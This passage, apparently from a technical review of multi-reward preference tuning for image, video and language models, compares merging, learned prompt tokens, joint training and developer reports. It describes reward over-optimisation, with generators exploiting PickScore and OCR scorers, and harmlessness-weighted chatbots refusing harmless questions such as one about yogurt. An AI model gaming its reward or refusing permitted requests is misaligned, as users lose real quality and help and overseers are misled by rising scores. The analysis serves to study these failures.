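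The paper concludes that adding rewards does not bring diminishing returns, but it also reports that reaching similar levels took 1.66 times as many steps. If the percentages are relative to the starting model, as in the main results, the three shared rewards also gained less with five rewards than with three after the same number of merges. With three, the equal average gained 29 per cent on GenEval, 3.5 per cent on PickScore and 51 per cent on OCR. Slower progress is to be expected, because an equal average of five experts gives each a coefficient of only one fifth. The number of experts to train also grows with the number of rewards, although they can train at the same time if there are enough processors. The image experiments used 32 Nvidia A100s.

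### Learned reward tokens

The merged model makes a single compromise between the rewards, and changing the coefficients means building another model. The researchers' second method, RaTE (reward-aware token embedding), lets the user control the compromise through the prompt. It learns one new token for each reward and leaves the network's other parameters unchanged. The user adds the tokens for the desired qualities to the end of the prompt.

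The training transfers an expert's behaviour to a token:

1. The expert for one reward generates a picture z from a prompt.
2. The algorithm mixes random noise ε into it, giving (1 − s)z + sε, where s sets the amount of noise.
3. The base model receives the noisy picture and the prompt with the new token added. It predicts the direction ε − z between picture and noise.
4. The squared error of this prediction changes only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three text encoders, so each token has three embeddings.

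This is ordinary flow-model training with the expert's pictures as data, and it needs no reward model. It uses about 16 per cent as much compute as training MapReduce LoRA.

| Tokens added to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| GenEval | 0.76 | 21.73 | 0.601 |
| PickScore | 0.69 | 22.05 | 0.591 |
| OCR | 0.68 | 21.72 | 0.623 |
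| GenEval, PickScore, OCR | 0.76 | 21.99 | 0.613 |

Each token mainly improves its own reward, and all three together improve every reward, but the gains are much smaller than the experts'. The GenEval token achieves about a third of its expert's gain, the PickScore token a sixth and the OCR token a fifteenth. A token can probably only use abilities that the frozen network already has, and the network can't spell long phrases correctly. Adding more tokens for the same reward hardly helps. With ten tokens instead of one, GenEval rises from 0.76 to 0.78 and OCR from 0.623 to 0.630, while PickScore falls slightly.

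The control is also coarse. A token is either present or absent, so the user can't ask for 70 per cent of one quality and 30 per cent of another. Token order has some influence, with GenEval scores between 0.72 and 0.76 across the six orders of the three tokens. Golan and colleagues also found that learned tokens gave weak control over Stable Diffusion 3.5 when they tried using them to input preference weights.

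The tokens did not work reliably on FLUX. The researchers attribute this to FLUX processing text and picture as one sequence, so that a changed token disturbs the representations of both, layer after layer. Stable Diffusion instead uses cross-attention, in which the picture draws information from the text.

This contrast is overstated, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 also lets text and picture influence each other. The researchers' LoRA settings for it include query matrices for the text, which are necessary only if information also flows from the picture to the text. A more likely explanation is that Stable Diffusion 3.5 keeps separate parameters for text and picture, whereas most of FLUX's layers use the same parameters for both. The paper does not test either explanation experimentally.

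## What changes when people or unseen reward models do the scoring

Most of the fronts described so far use scores from the same reward models used to train the generators. These scores alone can't distinguish real improvement from over-optimisation, so researchers also need scores from people or from reward models not used in training.

### How scores can rise while quality falls

Suppose that a chatbot gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. Plain answers have a true quality of 1 and good answers a true quality of 2. The starting model produces them about equally often, and the reward model scores both correctly. Once in 10,000 tries, the starting model also produces a useless answer with quality 0, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 3. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty of strength β then gives these averages:

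| Model | Share of overrated answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.04% | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| β = 0.2 | 2.9% | 2.02 | 1.94 |
| β = 0.1 | 81.5% | 2.82 | 0.37 |

As the penalty weakens down the table, quality improves at first, then collapses when useless answers, previously rare, become dominant. The training reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the collapse.

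Adding a second reward helps only if it gives a low score to the useless answers that exploit the first. At the ends of a front, where one reward has all the weight, even a good second reward can't help. Exploitation is therefore likely to be worst at the ends, but a higher score there still improves the hypervolume.

A fall in other scores doesn't prove that a model is exploiting its reward. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen 3.4 per cent after 200 steps and the two human-preference scores had barely moved. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP gained less than one further percentage point, while the drop in one preference score, HP, grew from 1.0 to 4.4 per cent. This could be exploitation or an ordinary alignment tax, in which pictures match the prompt better but look worse. Distinguishing the two requires another measure of the quality that training was meant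 to improve.

*MapReduce LoRA* reports that tuning for PickScore pushed the generator towards a narrow aesthetic style that scores well, while tuning for OCR made lettering larger and more prominent, whether or not it suited the scene. Large letters are easier for a program to read, and the OCR reward doesn't measure whether they fit the rest of the picture. The paper reports that repeated merging reduces both problems, but its evidence for this is a selection of example pictures.

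### Image scorers kept out of training

The researchers also scored their models with three reward models they hadn't used in training: VQAScore for the match with the prompt, MPS for human preference, and VILA for aesthetics, which it learned from people's comments on images. The scores below use prompts from PartiPrompts, a general collection that was also not used in training.

| Generator | Model | VQAScore | MPS | VILA |
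|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Starting model | 0.830 | 12.37 | 6.629 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore expert | 0.875 | 12.76 | 5.514 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Rewarded Soups | 0.862 | 12.73 | 6.650 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Joint, own reward | 0.834 | 12.36 | 6.513 |
| FLUX.1-dev | MapReduce LoRA | 0.875 | 12.95 | 6.572 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting model | 0.861 | 11.68 | 6.034 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore expert | 0.880 | 12.66 | 6.755 |
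| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Rewarded Soups | 0.875 | 12.13 | 6.194 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Joint, own reward | 0.881 | 12.00 | 6.113 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | MapReduce LoRA | 0.885 | 12.25 | 6.266 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | MapReduce LoRA and RaTE | 0.877 | 12.44 | 7.238 |

The clearest warning is the PickScore expert on FLUX, which loses more than a point on VILA. Its VQAScore and MPS both rise, so it would have looked like a success if those were the only two checks. MPS is also a weak check on PickScore, because both are trained to predict which generated image people will prefer, and both may score the same features too highly.

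On Stable Diffusion, tuning for the same reward raised VILA. One possible reason is that the PickScore expert had a small KL penalty on Stable Diffusion but none on FLUX. This left the FLUX expert free to drift, as in the last row of the invented example, although it trained for fewer steps. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the two generators differ in other ways.

Merging the experts recovers most of the loss in VILA score. Choosing one of the three first-round FLUX experts at random for each picture would give an average of 6.26. Averaging their parameters, as Rewarded Soups does, gives 6.65, slightly above the starting model. MapReduce LoRA keeps more of the expert's PickScore gain than Rewarded Soups does, but ends slightly below the starting model on VILA. Neither method dominates the other on the held-out scores for FLUX, although MapReduce LoRA dominated Rewarded Soups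 on the training rewards.

MapReduce LoRA's lead over joint training holds up better on held-out scores. On FLUX, the joint run came close to MapReduce LoRA on GenEval and OCR, but it barely improved any held-out score, and its VILA score fell. On Stable Diffusion, MapReduce LoRA beat the joint run on all three held-out scores, though by only 0.004 on VQAScore.

None of the three scorers reliably detects the symptoms the researchers saw in the pictures. Each scorer judges one image at a time, but a narrow style is only visible across a set of images, so a generator that gave every prompt the same attractive lighting and composition could still score well on every picture. Oversized lettering is hard to detect with PartiPrompts because most of its prompts don't ask for text. The OCR expert on Stable Diffusion loses only 0.02 on VILA.

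The paper's introduction cites held-out gains of 1.85 per cent on VQAScore, 6.49 per cent on MPS and 19.96 per cent on VILA as evidence of robustness. These figures are for Stable Diffusion with RaTE, the added prompt tokens. The tokens account for most of the VILA gain, adding 0.97 points after merging added only 0.23, but they lower VQAScore. The large VILA gain could mean that the pictures are much more attractive or that VILA overrates their style, and the scores don't show which.

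The MapReduce LoRA paper also claims larger gains than CaPO, which trains on pairs of images chosen by calibrated scores. CaPO used VQAScore, MPS and VILA as training rewards and improved them by 0.66, 1.42 and 2.59 per cent. MapReduce LoRA improved them by 2.78, 4.89 and 3.85 per cent without training on them. However, the two methods started from different models. CaPO's figures are for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which already scored 0.908 on VQAScore and 13.39 on MPS before tuning. MapReduce LoRA's tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 reaches only 0.885 and 12.25, so it had more room to improve. The two papers may also have used different test settings, as the MapReduce LoRA researchers copied CaPO's figures because its code was not available.

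Ba and colleagues, who move images towards a separate Pareto front for each prompt, also tested their model with three scorers not used in training, an aesthetic predictor, PickScore and ImageReward. It had the highest average on all three, ahead of every individual expert, merged model and joint run they tested, but the gains were small. PickScore rose from 22.74 to 22.82, and if its points follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead means winning about 52 per cent of comparisons.

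### Re-scoring the same answers

Lee and colleagues used a cleaner design for text. They rescored the answers that every method had already given to the harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, using one unseen reward model for each quality, so any change in the ranking comes from the scoring. MAESTRO, their steerable model, still had the outermost front on both datasets, BeaverTails and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The front of Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt, fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

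Their explanation is that Rewards-in-Context learns to imitate answers labelled with particular reward models' scores, so it depends more on those models than the other methods do. This is plausible, but the contrast between its results under the training scorers and the new ones is smaller than they suggest. They write that the method does well under its training scorers, yet it already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on BeaverTails. The results under the new scorers appear only as plots, so it is unclear how much further it fell.

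Re-scoring also exposed a fault that affected every method. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals high, while the unseen one scored them low. Under the new scorers, the harmlessness-heavy half of every front got worse on both qualities.

In such cases the trade-off comes from a scoring error. A useful answer about yogurt is also harmless, so it dominates a refusal, but the faulty scorer places the two at opposite ends of a front. Better training on the same rewards would only make the useless end more extreme. Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the more reliable comparison because its prompts are actually harmful, which makes refusal appropriate.

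The check worked because the second scorer didn't share the first one's mistake. If both had learned from the same human comparisons, the second might also have favoured needless refusals, and its agreement would have looked like confirmation. A reward model therefore isn't independent just because it wasn't used in training. Its independence also depends on its data, the people who labelled them and the instructions those people followed.

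Re-scoring also left out humour and helpfulness, the pair on which MAESTRO had its largest advantage. Its hypervolume was 27 per cent above that of Bone Soups on this pair, compared with 12 per cent for harmlessness and helpfulness. The training score for humour comes from a classifier that, as Lee and colleagues use it, favours short, casual replies over long explanations. For humour, MAESTRO's prompt similarly tells the model to be brief and casual and to ask quick questions or add playful asides. A model can score well on this measure without being funny, so only a different humour scorer or human readers could show whether MAESTRO's replies are funny.

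### Human comparisons

Much of the evidence on images includes no systematic human ratings. *MapReduce LoRA* reports none for any of its models. The main comparisons for ParetoSlider, Golan and colleagues' steerable image and video model, also use automatic scorers and example pictures.

Ba and colleagues had ten annotators compare pairs of images, one from the optimal-transport method and one from a rival, shown in random order. The annotators judged faithfulness to the prompt and visual appeal. The 300 prompts were a random sample from DiffusionDB, a public dataset. The table shows how often the optimal-transport method won.

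| Opponent | Win rate of optimal transport |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.3% |
| Expert for HP | 61.3% |
| Expert for HPS | 74.2% |
| Merged experts, equal weights | 74.2% |
| Weighted sum (2:3:2:3) | 79.6% |
| Prompt-specific target for each reward | 68.8% |
| Prompt-specific targets, combined by weights | 73.1% |

The last two competing methods also set targets for each prompt but don't use optimal transport to match images with targets. The wins over them suggest that the matching step helps, beyond the benefit of per-prompt targets.

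The human win rate of nearly 80 per cent in the abstract is against the weighted sum, the weakest opponent in the table. The expert trained only on HP came much closer. The unrounded percentages also suggest a smaller study than the 300 prompts imply, because all seven match whole numbers of wins out of 93. For example, 61.29 per cent is 57 wins out of 93, but it matches no whole number of wins out of 300. If each opponent had 93 independent judgements, the 95 per cent interval for the win over the HP expert would run from about 51 to 71 per cent, with its lower end only just above an even split. The leads over the other opponents are well outside the range of chance.

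People preferred the new method's image to the starting model's 76 per cent of the time. Automatic win rates, measured on another set of prompts, varied widely, from 44 per cent for CLIP to 85 per cent for HP. The figures are only roughly comparable because the prompts differ, but a developer relying on CLIP would have concluded that training had made the model worse.

The human results also give some support to the claim that accurate reward models are safer to train on. HP predicts human choices more accurately than HPS, and the HP expert won 39 per cent of its comparisons with the optimal-transport model, while the HPS expert won 26 per cent. This evidence comes from only one pair of experts, however, and the final stage of the optimal-transport method also trained on HP, which may have made its images more like the HP expert's.

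A single win rate can't show a Pareto front. The annotators considered both faithfulness and appeal, but the published table gives only one win rate per opponent. A model could win 80 per cent of the time on appeal and 40 per cent on faithfulness and still come out ahead overall. The raters chose how to weight the two criteria, and those weights are unknown.

A human study designed to measure a Pareto front would ask people about each quality separately and compare several settings of the model against the same fixed set of reference images. The win rate on each question is the average of a reward that is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so dominance and hypervolume apply to win rates just as they do to a reward model's scores. With five slider settings and two questions, collecting 100 judgements for each setting on each question would take 1,000 judgements. The study would also show whether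 people notice a difference between neighbouring settings.

People can also repeat a reward model's mistakes. PickScore was trained on people's choices between pictures, so if the style it scores highest wins quick comparisons, new raters who answer the same question may choose that style too. Showing them pictures for a dozen prompts side by side would let them see how similar the pictures are. Human raters also aren't perfectly consistent with one another, as the disagreements among InstructGPT's labelers showed.

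A cheaper option is an automatic monitor like the one Ba and colleagues used during training. They collected images from the early, mild stages of collapse under each reward model and used a vision-language model to summarise the warning signs. In a test on 200 samples, GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B and 84.0 per cent for GLM-4.5V, both open models. Each check with GPT-4o cost 1.5 cents. The value of these figures depends on how many samples showed signs of collapse. If only a tenth did, a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 90 per cent. The monitor can also miss new kinds of collapse, because its instructions describe the kinds people have already found.

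### When an automatic test ages

GenEval's scores can also become less accurate as image generators improve, a problem called benchmark drift. The benchmark dates from 2023 and relies on an object detector that stays the same while the generated images change.

Drift can occur even if the detector's error rates never change. Suppose it wrongly fails 8 per cent of correct pictures and wrongly passes 20 per cent of incorrect ones. An early generator that gets 30 per cent of pictures right would score 42 per cent, 12 points too high. A later one that gets 95 per cent right would score 88 per cent, 7 points too low. The true improvement is 65 points, but the measured improvement is only 46. In practice, the error rates change too, because newer generators produce styles and arrangements that may not appear in the detector's training data.

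By December 2025, GenEval's automatic score had moved far enough from human judgement for researchers to publish a successor, GenEval 2.

Drift matters most when scores are close to the maximum. On Stable Diffusion, the GenEval expert, the joint run and MapReduce LoRA all scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on GenEval, and differences that small could come from the detector. These models also trained on GenEval as a reward, which could have favored whatever the detector accepts most easily. The large rise from the starting model's 0.68 is more credible, because VQAScore on prompts from another benchmark, GenAI-Bench, also rose from 0.744 to 0.782 for both the GenEval expert and MapReduce LoRA. However, VQAScore also relies on a fixed model, so it can drift in the same way.

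## What developers of released models report

Most experiments so far test a new method on a model that somebody else built. Companies that build models also have to balance several preferences, and some describe how they do it in technical reports.

### An image generator and an image editor

*JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese retailer JD that generates and edits pictures. In the final training stage of the image generator, the researchers used Flow-GRPO with one reward model for aesthetics and another for how well the picture matches the prompt. They write that several rewards give a more balanced target, but their formula contains only one. They don't explain how they combined or weighted the two scores, or report how well training on either reward alone worked.

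The developers do give weights for an earlier stage, the selection of pictures for fine-tuning. Human annotators scored each candidate 5, 4, 3 or 0 for aesthetics, density of information and purity of style, with weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent respectively. A picture with scores of 5, 3 and 3 has a weighted score of 4, the same as one with 3, 5 and 5. These weights push the generator towards a particular compromise before reinforcement learning begins.

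An image editor should follow the user's instruction and leave the rest of the picture alone, but it can get a perfect consistency score by returning the original picture unchanged. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and have equal weights, doing nothing earns half the maximum reward. Song and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted sum of the two scores with a rule that keeps the reward low whenever the instruction-following score is low. They don't give the formula, but multiplying the scores would have this effect. The rule resembles Liu and colleagues' advice to reward brevity only when an answer is correct.

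Both scores come from Gemini-3-Flash, a general vision-language model from Google, which first describes the differences between the two pictures and then scores them. A third reward, for naturalness, comes from HPSv3, a model of human preferences. The researchers turn each reward into an advantage and take a weighted sum of the advantages, but they don't publish the weighting.

They compare the editor before and after this stage on the GEdit benchmark:

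| Instructions | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Following the instruction | 8.566 | 8.829 |
| English | Perceptual quality | 8.114 | 8.120 |
| Chinese | Following the instruction | 8.180 | 8.618 |
| Chinese | Perceptual quality | 7.882 | 8.119 |

The tuned editor dominates the earlier one on these scores, although perceptual quality hardly changed for English instructions. The comparison covers the whole stage, so it doesn't show how much the conditional rule contributed or whether other weights would have improved perceptual quality more.

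### Four equal weights for video

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) covers an open video generator with about 13 billion parameters, and it does publish the weights. Each of these four rewards has a weight of 1:

- the average HPSv3 score of all the frames, using a fixed, general prompt, for visual quality;
- the HPSv3 score of the best 30 per cent of frames, using the video's own caption, for the match with the text;
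- a motion score from a model that sees the video in greyscale, so that it can't favour particular colours;
- a score from another model for the match between text and video.

The three qualities are weighted unequally even though the four rewards have equal weights. Two of the rewards measure the match with the text, so that quality gets up to half the total weight, while motion gets a quarter.

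LongCat-Video's developers normalise each reward separately before adding, as GDPO does, but with a different divisor. For each reward, they find the standard deviation within each prompt's group of videos and divide by the largest one in the batch. Suppose motion scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 for one prompt and 1.0 for another. Ordinary GRPO would give both prompts advantages of the same typical size, but this divisor makes the first prompt's advantages a fifth as large as the second's. The developers chose it because small differences in score are more likely to be reward model errors.

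The developers also claim that training on several rewards together prevents over-optimisation of any one. In their example, training on HPSv3 alone pushed the model towards static videos, and adding the motion reward counteracted this. Their other evidence is a set of curves showing the training rewards rising together, but training rewards can rise while quality falls. The report's ablations test other parts of the algorithm, so they don't show whether equal weights were a good choice.

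The evaluation scores several qualities separately, as a Pareto comparison requires. When animating a given picture, LongCat-Video scored 3.27 for visual quality, the highest of the four models tested. It scored 3.59 for motion and 4.04 for faithfulness to the source picture, where the best scores were 3.80 and 4.18. Because it led on visual quality, none of the other three dominates it on these separate qualities, yet it had the lowest overall score, 3.17, compared with 3.35 for the commercial model Seedance 1.0. The four models differ in much more than their rewards, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. According to *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, Seedance 1.0 was also trained on several rewards, for prompt adherence, plausible motion and visual fidelity.

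### Merging the work of six teams

In 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2. It used the safety model's score for an answer if the prompt was marked as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise. All users received the same fixed compromise between helpfulness and safety.

*Command A* (2025) describes a different approach from the company Cohere, which merges experts in a model with 111 billion parameters:

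1. Cohere trained a general instruction-following model and tuned six copies of it on example answers. Their specialities were code, safety, mathematics, answering from retrieved documents, languages other than English, and long texts.
2. It averaged the parameters of the six experts, trained six new experts from the result and averaged those too. Mathematics and code could use checkable rewards, while safety used pairs of answers.
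3. It then polished the merged model by alternating between preference pairs and reinforcement learning on a reward model of human preferences.

This is much like two rounds of repeated merging, but with a different kind of training in each round. Most of the experts also cover different tasks. Questions about code and requests for dangerous instructions are different prompts, so answering one well need not make answers to the other worse. Helpfulness and safety can conflict within a single answer, and Cohere handles much of that conflict when training the safety expert, by giving equal weight to a preference loss that teaches helpfulness and a loss on example answers that teaches safety. But the biggest improvement in answering both safely and helpfully came from the polishing stage, after the merging.

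Cohere found the merging coefficients by manual search, guided by about 500 evaluation metrics. Raising an expert's coefficient usually improved its own domain, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict. More complex merging methods didn't improve results significantly. Merging the strongest experts didn't always produce the best model. Cohere therefore made trial merges of mathematics experts with instruction-following experts first, and used the results to choose Pareto-optimal candidates for the full merge. It also added a little data from other domains to each expert's training to keep the experts compatible, and concluded that consistency between experts matters more than maximizing each expert's performance. Xu and colleagues' experiments with filtered data are consistent with this conclusion.

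The report's section on merging gives neither the final coefficients nor figures for these comparisons. Cohere must have scored many merges of the same experts on the same metrics during its search. Publishing those scores would have given readers a measured Pareto front for a very large model.

Cohere gives its business customers a limited choice of trade-off. They can select one of two safety modes in the text that precedes a conversation. The strict mode avoids sensitive topics and profanity altogether, while the contextual mode allows factual discussion of them and permits sexual content. Both modes are preset, and customers can't choose a setting between them.

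### Joint training and specialist teachers

In its reports on its open Nemotron models, NVIDIA favours training on many rewards at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that joint training was more stable and less prone to over-optimisation than training in stages, which often damaged some abilities. The evidence is a plot of scores on many benchmarks rising during a single joint run, with no staged run for comparison.

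NVIDIA changed its training procedure between models. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company first trained jointly on tasks with checkable answers, then on software engineering, and finally on human preferences. It separated software engineering because those tasks take much longer to run and would have delayed the others. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one stage that includes safety, chat and instruction-following as well as mathematics and code.

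*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes joint training on checkable answers and human preferences. Each answer is scored only by the checking program or reward model for its kind of prompt, so an answer about mathematics gets no chat score. The objective is still a weighted sum in effect. If a fraction sᵢ of the prompts belongs to domain i and Jᵢ is the average reward there, the average reward over all prompts is s₁J₁ + … + sₙJₙ. Each domain's share of the prompts therefore acts as its preference weight, although GRPO's normalisation changes the effect.

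For the larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA then trained several specialist teachers from a shared checkpoint and transferred their abilities to one student. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher for that domain rates every token t of the answer. The token's advantage is

log π_teacher(t | h) − log π_student(t | h),

where h is the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. Unlike merging, this never averages the specialists' parameters. Prompts that belong to no specialist go to a frozen copy of the student, which discourages change on those prompts much as a KL penalty does.

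NVIDIA publishes how it divided the prompts between the teachers:

| Teacher | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that require several actions | 35% | none |
| Reasoning | 25% | none |
| Human preferences | 20% | 30% |
| Use of tools on images | 15% | 20% |
| Visual reasoning | none | 20% |
| Video | none | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

The order matters because some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell. NVIDIA put the abilities that improved fastest in the first stage, then used the frozen copy in the second stage to preserve them while the student learned from the other teachers. These shares are the closest thing in the report to preference weights between domains, but NVIDIA doesn't compare them with other shares in its description of this stage.

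The teacher for human preferences handles most conflicts within a single answer. A reward model scores each of the teacher's answers on several criteria by comparing it with a fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4 31B. NVIDIA now averages these scores instead of using one overall score. Averaging gives each criterion an explicit, equal weight, whereas an overall score leaves the weighting to the reward model.

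The video teacher has a more precise rule for balancing correctness against length. A correct answer gets the full reward if its reasoning is no longer than 1,024 tokens. Beyond that, the reward falls linearly to 95 per cent at 4,096 tokens and stays there. On multiple-choice questions, a wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a language model built for a company to run on its own computers, reaches a different conclusion about joint training. In preliminary experiments, joint training repeatedly made the model worse at following instructions, because it became less strict about the user's constraints as it improved on the other rewards. The researchers instead trained three experts separately and merged them with SLERP, which moves between two sets of parameters along an arc. They then briefly fine-tuned the merged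 model on example answers. Both findings could be true, because NVIDIA compared joint training with successive stages, while these researchers compared it with separate experts. The models, tasks and mixtures of prompts also differed.

### What the reports disclose

The table summarises the descriptions of preference tuning. A test counts only if it concerns the way the rewards were combined.

| Model | Rewards | Combination | Weights published | Test | User's choice |
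|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI-Image | Aesthetics, match with prompt | Not explained | No | None | One compromise |
| JoyAI-Image-Edit | Instruction, consistency, naturalness | Conditional rule, then weighted sum | No | None; only the whole stage | One compromise |
| LongCat-Video | Four scores for visuals, motion and text match | Weighted sum after separate normalisation | Yes, all 1 | Examples of training on one reward | One compromise |
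| Command A | Separate rewards for each expert, then human preferences | Merging, then polishing | No, manual search | Described without figures | Two safety modes for business customers |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Separate rewards for each domain | Joint training, then specialist teachers | Partly: prompt shares for teachers, equal criteria | None | One compromise |

These reports are good evidence that a method can work at full scale. Developers have released models that used weighted sums, conditional rules, merging or joint training. No model in the table takes a user's preference weights as an input, and none is described as using Chebyshev scalarisation or the multiple-gradient method. Five models from four developers are too few to show what the industry as a whole does.

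A method that developers keep using at scale also does not necessarily reach the best Pareto front. Cohere values merging partly because separate teams can work in parallel and the company can easily rebalance the model afterwards. It might not have kept a method that scored slightly better but required every team to share one training run. Developers also have little reason to publish all the combinations that failed.

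None of these descriptions includes a Pareto front or a controlled comparison of ways to combine the rewards. In such a comparison, developers would start from one model, keep the data and compute the same, change only how they combine the rewards, and score every resulting model on each quality. A ranking against rival products can't replace this comparison, because those products also differ in size, data and architecture.

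### What open training software offers

Open software makes such comparisons easier. *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a free program for tuning image and video generators by reinforcement learning. The program supports three families of training algorithm, including GRPO and DiffusionNFT, and several generators, such as FLUX, Qwen-Image and the video model WAN. Models, algorithms and rewards are separate components that the developer combines in a configuration file.

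The program can combine several rewards by taking a weighted sum or by normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does. It accepts reward models that score one output at a time and those that rank a group, and it loads each reward model only once, even if several rewards use it. Developers can add another way of combining rewards by writing one new function.

The software also processes the prompts once before training and stores the results, so the text encoders don't have to stay in memory. On FLUX.1-dev, this cut the time per training step from 144 to 83 seconds and the peak memory per processor from 61 to 53 gigabytes.

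Ping and colleagues ran experiments to check that their program works. Three algorithms trained on PickScore reproduced the improvements reported in earlier papers. The researchers did not compare the two ways of combining rewards, although they could have done so by changing a setting in the program.

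## How to judge a claim to be the state of the art

A method is the state of the art if it gives the best results anyone has reported on a task. With one score, readers can check this by sorting the results. With several scores, two methods can each be best for some users, so the claim means little unless it specifies the methods compared, the measure and the amount of training. *MapReduce LoRA* claims in its abstract that repeated merging and RaTE, its learned prompt tokens, set "a new state-of-the-art multi-preference alignment recipe across modalities". The researchers also published the scores of more than a hundred merged models, so readers can test much of this claim.

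### Comparing points and fronts

Dominance is the strongest evidence because it holds for every set of preference weights. On both image generators, repeated merging dominates Rewarded Soups, which merges the experts once. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, neither repeated merging nor joint training dominates the other, because the better joint run leads on GenEval and OCR while repeated merging leads on PickScore. Adding RaTE still leaves joint training ahead on OCR, by 0.942 to 0.936.

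The better model therefore depends on the user. On a scale where 0 is the starting model's score and 1 is the score of the expert trained on that reward, joint training leads by 0.04 on GenEval and 0.06 on OCR, while repeated merging without RaTE leads by 0.31 on PickScore. If a user gives PickScore a weight of w and splits the rest equally between the other two, joint training is better when w is below about 0.14. Most users who care about how a picture looks would choose the merged model, but someone who needs correct signs and labels might not.

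A claim about a Pareto front also has to hold for the whole front, not just for one model on it. *MapReduce LoRA* lists dozens of mixtures from the first three rounds on Stable Diffusion. None of them dominates the joint run, because every mixture that reaches the joint run's GenEval score of 0.91 scores 0.90 or less on OCR. The joint run is therefore on the measured front if all the published models are plotted together.

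On FLUX.1-dev, repeated merging does dominate both joint runs, but it leads the closer one by only 0.01 on GenEval and 0.005 on OCR.

### Training budgets

A method can outperform another because it trained for longer. The Rewarded Soups baseline, which is the first merge, had much less training than the final model on all three generators. Every image-training step used a batch of 576, so the number of steps is a reasonable measure of training compute.

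| Model | Steps before the first merge | Steps in all rounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 10,200 | 20,200 | 2.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5,200 | 17,450 | 3.4 |
| HunyuanVideo | 395 | 895 | 2.3 |

The test with a fixed number of steps partly answers this objection. If the four-merge model in that test performed like the one in the main results, a single merge with the full budget would score about 0.81 on GenEval, 22.33 on PickScore and 0.83 on OCR. The first merge scored 0.79, 22.28 and 0.81, so longer training would have closed only about a quarter of the gap. This estimate is rough because the researchers ran the test at lower numerical precision than the main evaluation. There is no such test for FLUX, where the difference in training is largest.

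The joint runs used the same settings as the merging rounds and about as many steps as all those rounds combined. This makes the comparison fairer, but the tuning may still be unequal, because settings that suit a single reward may not suit a mixture. The second joint recipe failed on Stable Diffusion but worked well on FLUX, so the performance of such a baseline can depend heavily on the model. The comparison would be stronger if each method had the same number of trial runs to find its best settings.

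On video, the merged model's lead over the first-round experts means little if their 200 or so steps of training were too few. The scores from later rounds give an indication:

| Round | Visual-quality expert, gain per 100 steps | Motion expert, gain per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Visual quality was still rising about as fast in the third round as in the first, so the first-round expert was probably far from its peak when its training stopped. At half its initial pace, the expert would have improved from 4.37 to about 5.0 in another 240 steps, passing the merged model's 4.81. Progress on motion slowed, so the motion comparison is more convincing. The video results don't include a joint training run, although the two rewards hardly conflict and joint training would probably be easy.

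The researchers also reproduced the video experts themselves. They followed the published code for DanceGRPO but trained LoRA adapters instead of the whole network, and they report that the code's configuration differs from the one in the DanceGRPO paper. Their own paper's introduction still calls the results the state of the art among post-trained diffusion systems. That claim would require a comparison with other groups' best models.

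### Percentages and other scales

The headline percentages for Stable Diffusion measure how much the model with RaTE improved on the untuned generator. A claim to be the state of the art depends on the improvement over the best rival. Compared with the better joint run, the same model scored 1 per cent higher on GenEval and 3 per cent higher on PickScore, but 0.6 per cent lower on OCR.

PickScore's zero is also arbitrary. Subtracting 20 from every PickScore would change the headline gain from 4.6 per cent to 56 per cent, even though the pictures would be the same. If PickScore's points follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gain of 0.99 points means that the tuned model's picture would win about 73 per cent of comparisons with the starting model's, which is a larger improvement than "4.6 per cent" suggests.

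A better scale is the final model's gain as a share of a dedicated expert's gain, as in the earlier comparison with Rewarded Soups. The table also shows gains relative to the "best expert", the highest-scoring expert from any of the first three rounds, because some later experts scored higher than the first ones.

| Model and score | Percentage gain | Share of first-round expert's gain | Share of best expert's gain |
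|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion with RaTE, GenEval | 36.1% | 96% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion with RaTE, PickScore | 4.6% | 63% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion with RaTE, OCR | 55.7% | 101% | 95% |
| FLUX, GenEval | 32.7% | 96% | 85% |
| FLUX, PickScore | 4.3% | 61% | 50% |
| FLUX, OCR | 67.1% | 96% | 96% |
| HunyuanVideo, visual quality | 48.1% | 139% | 88% |
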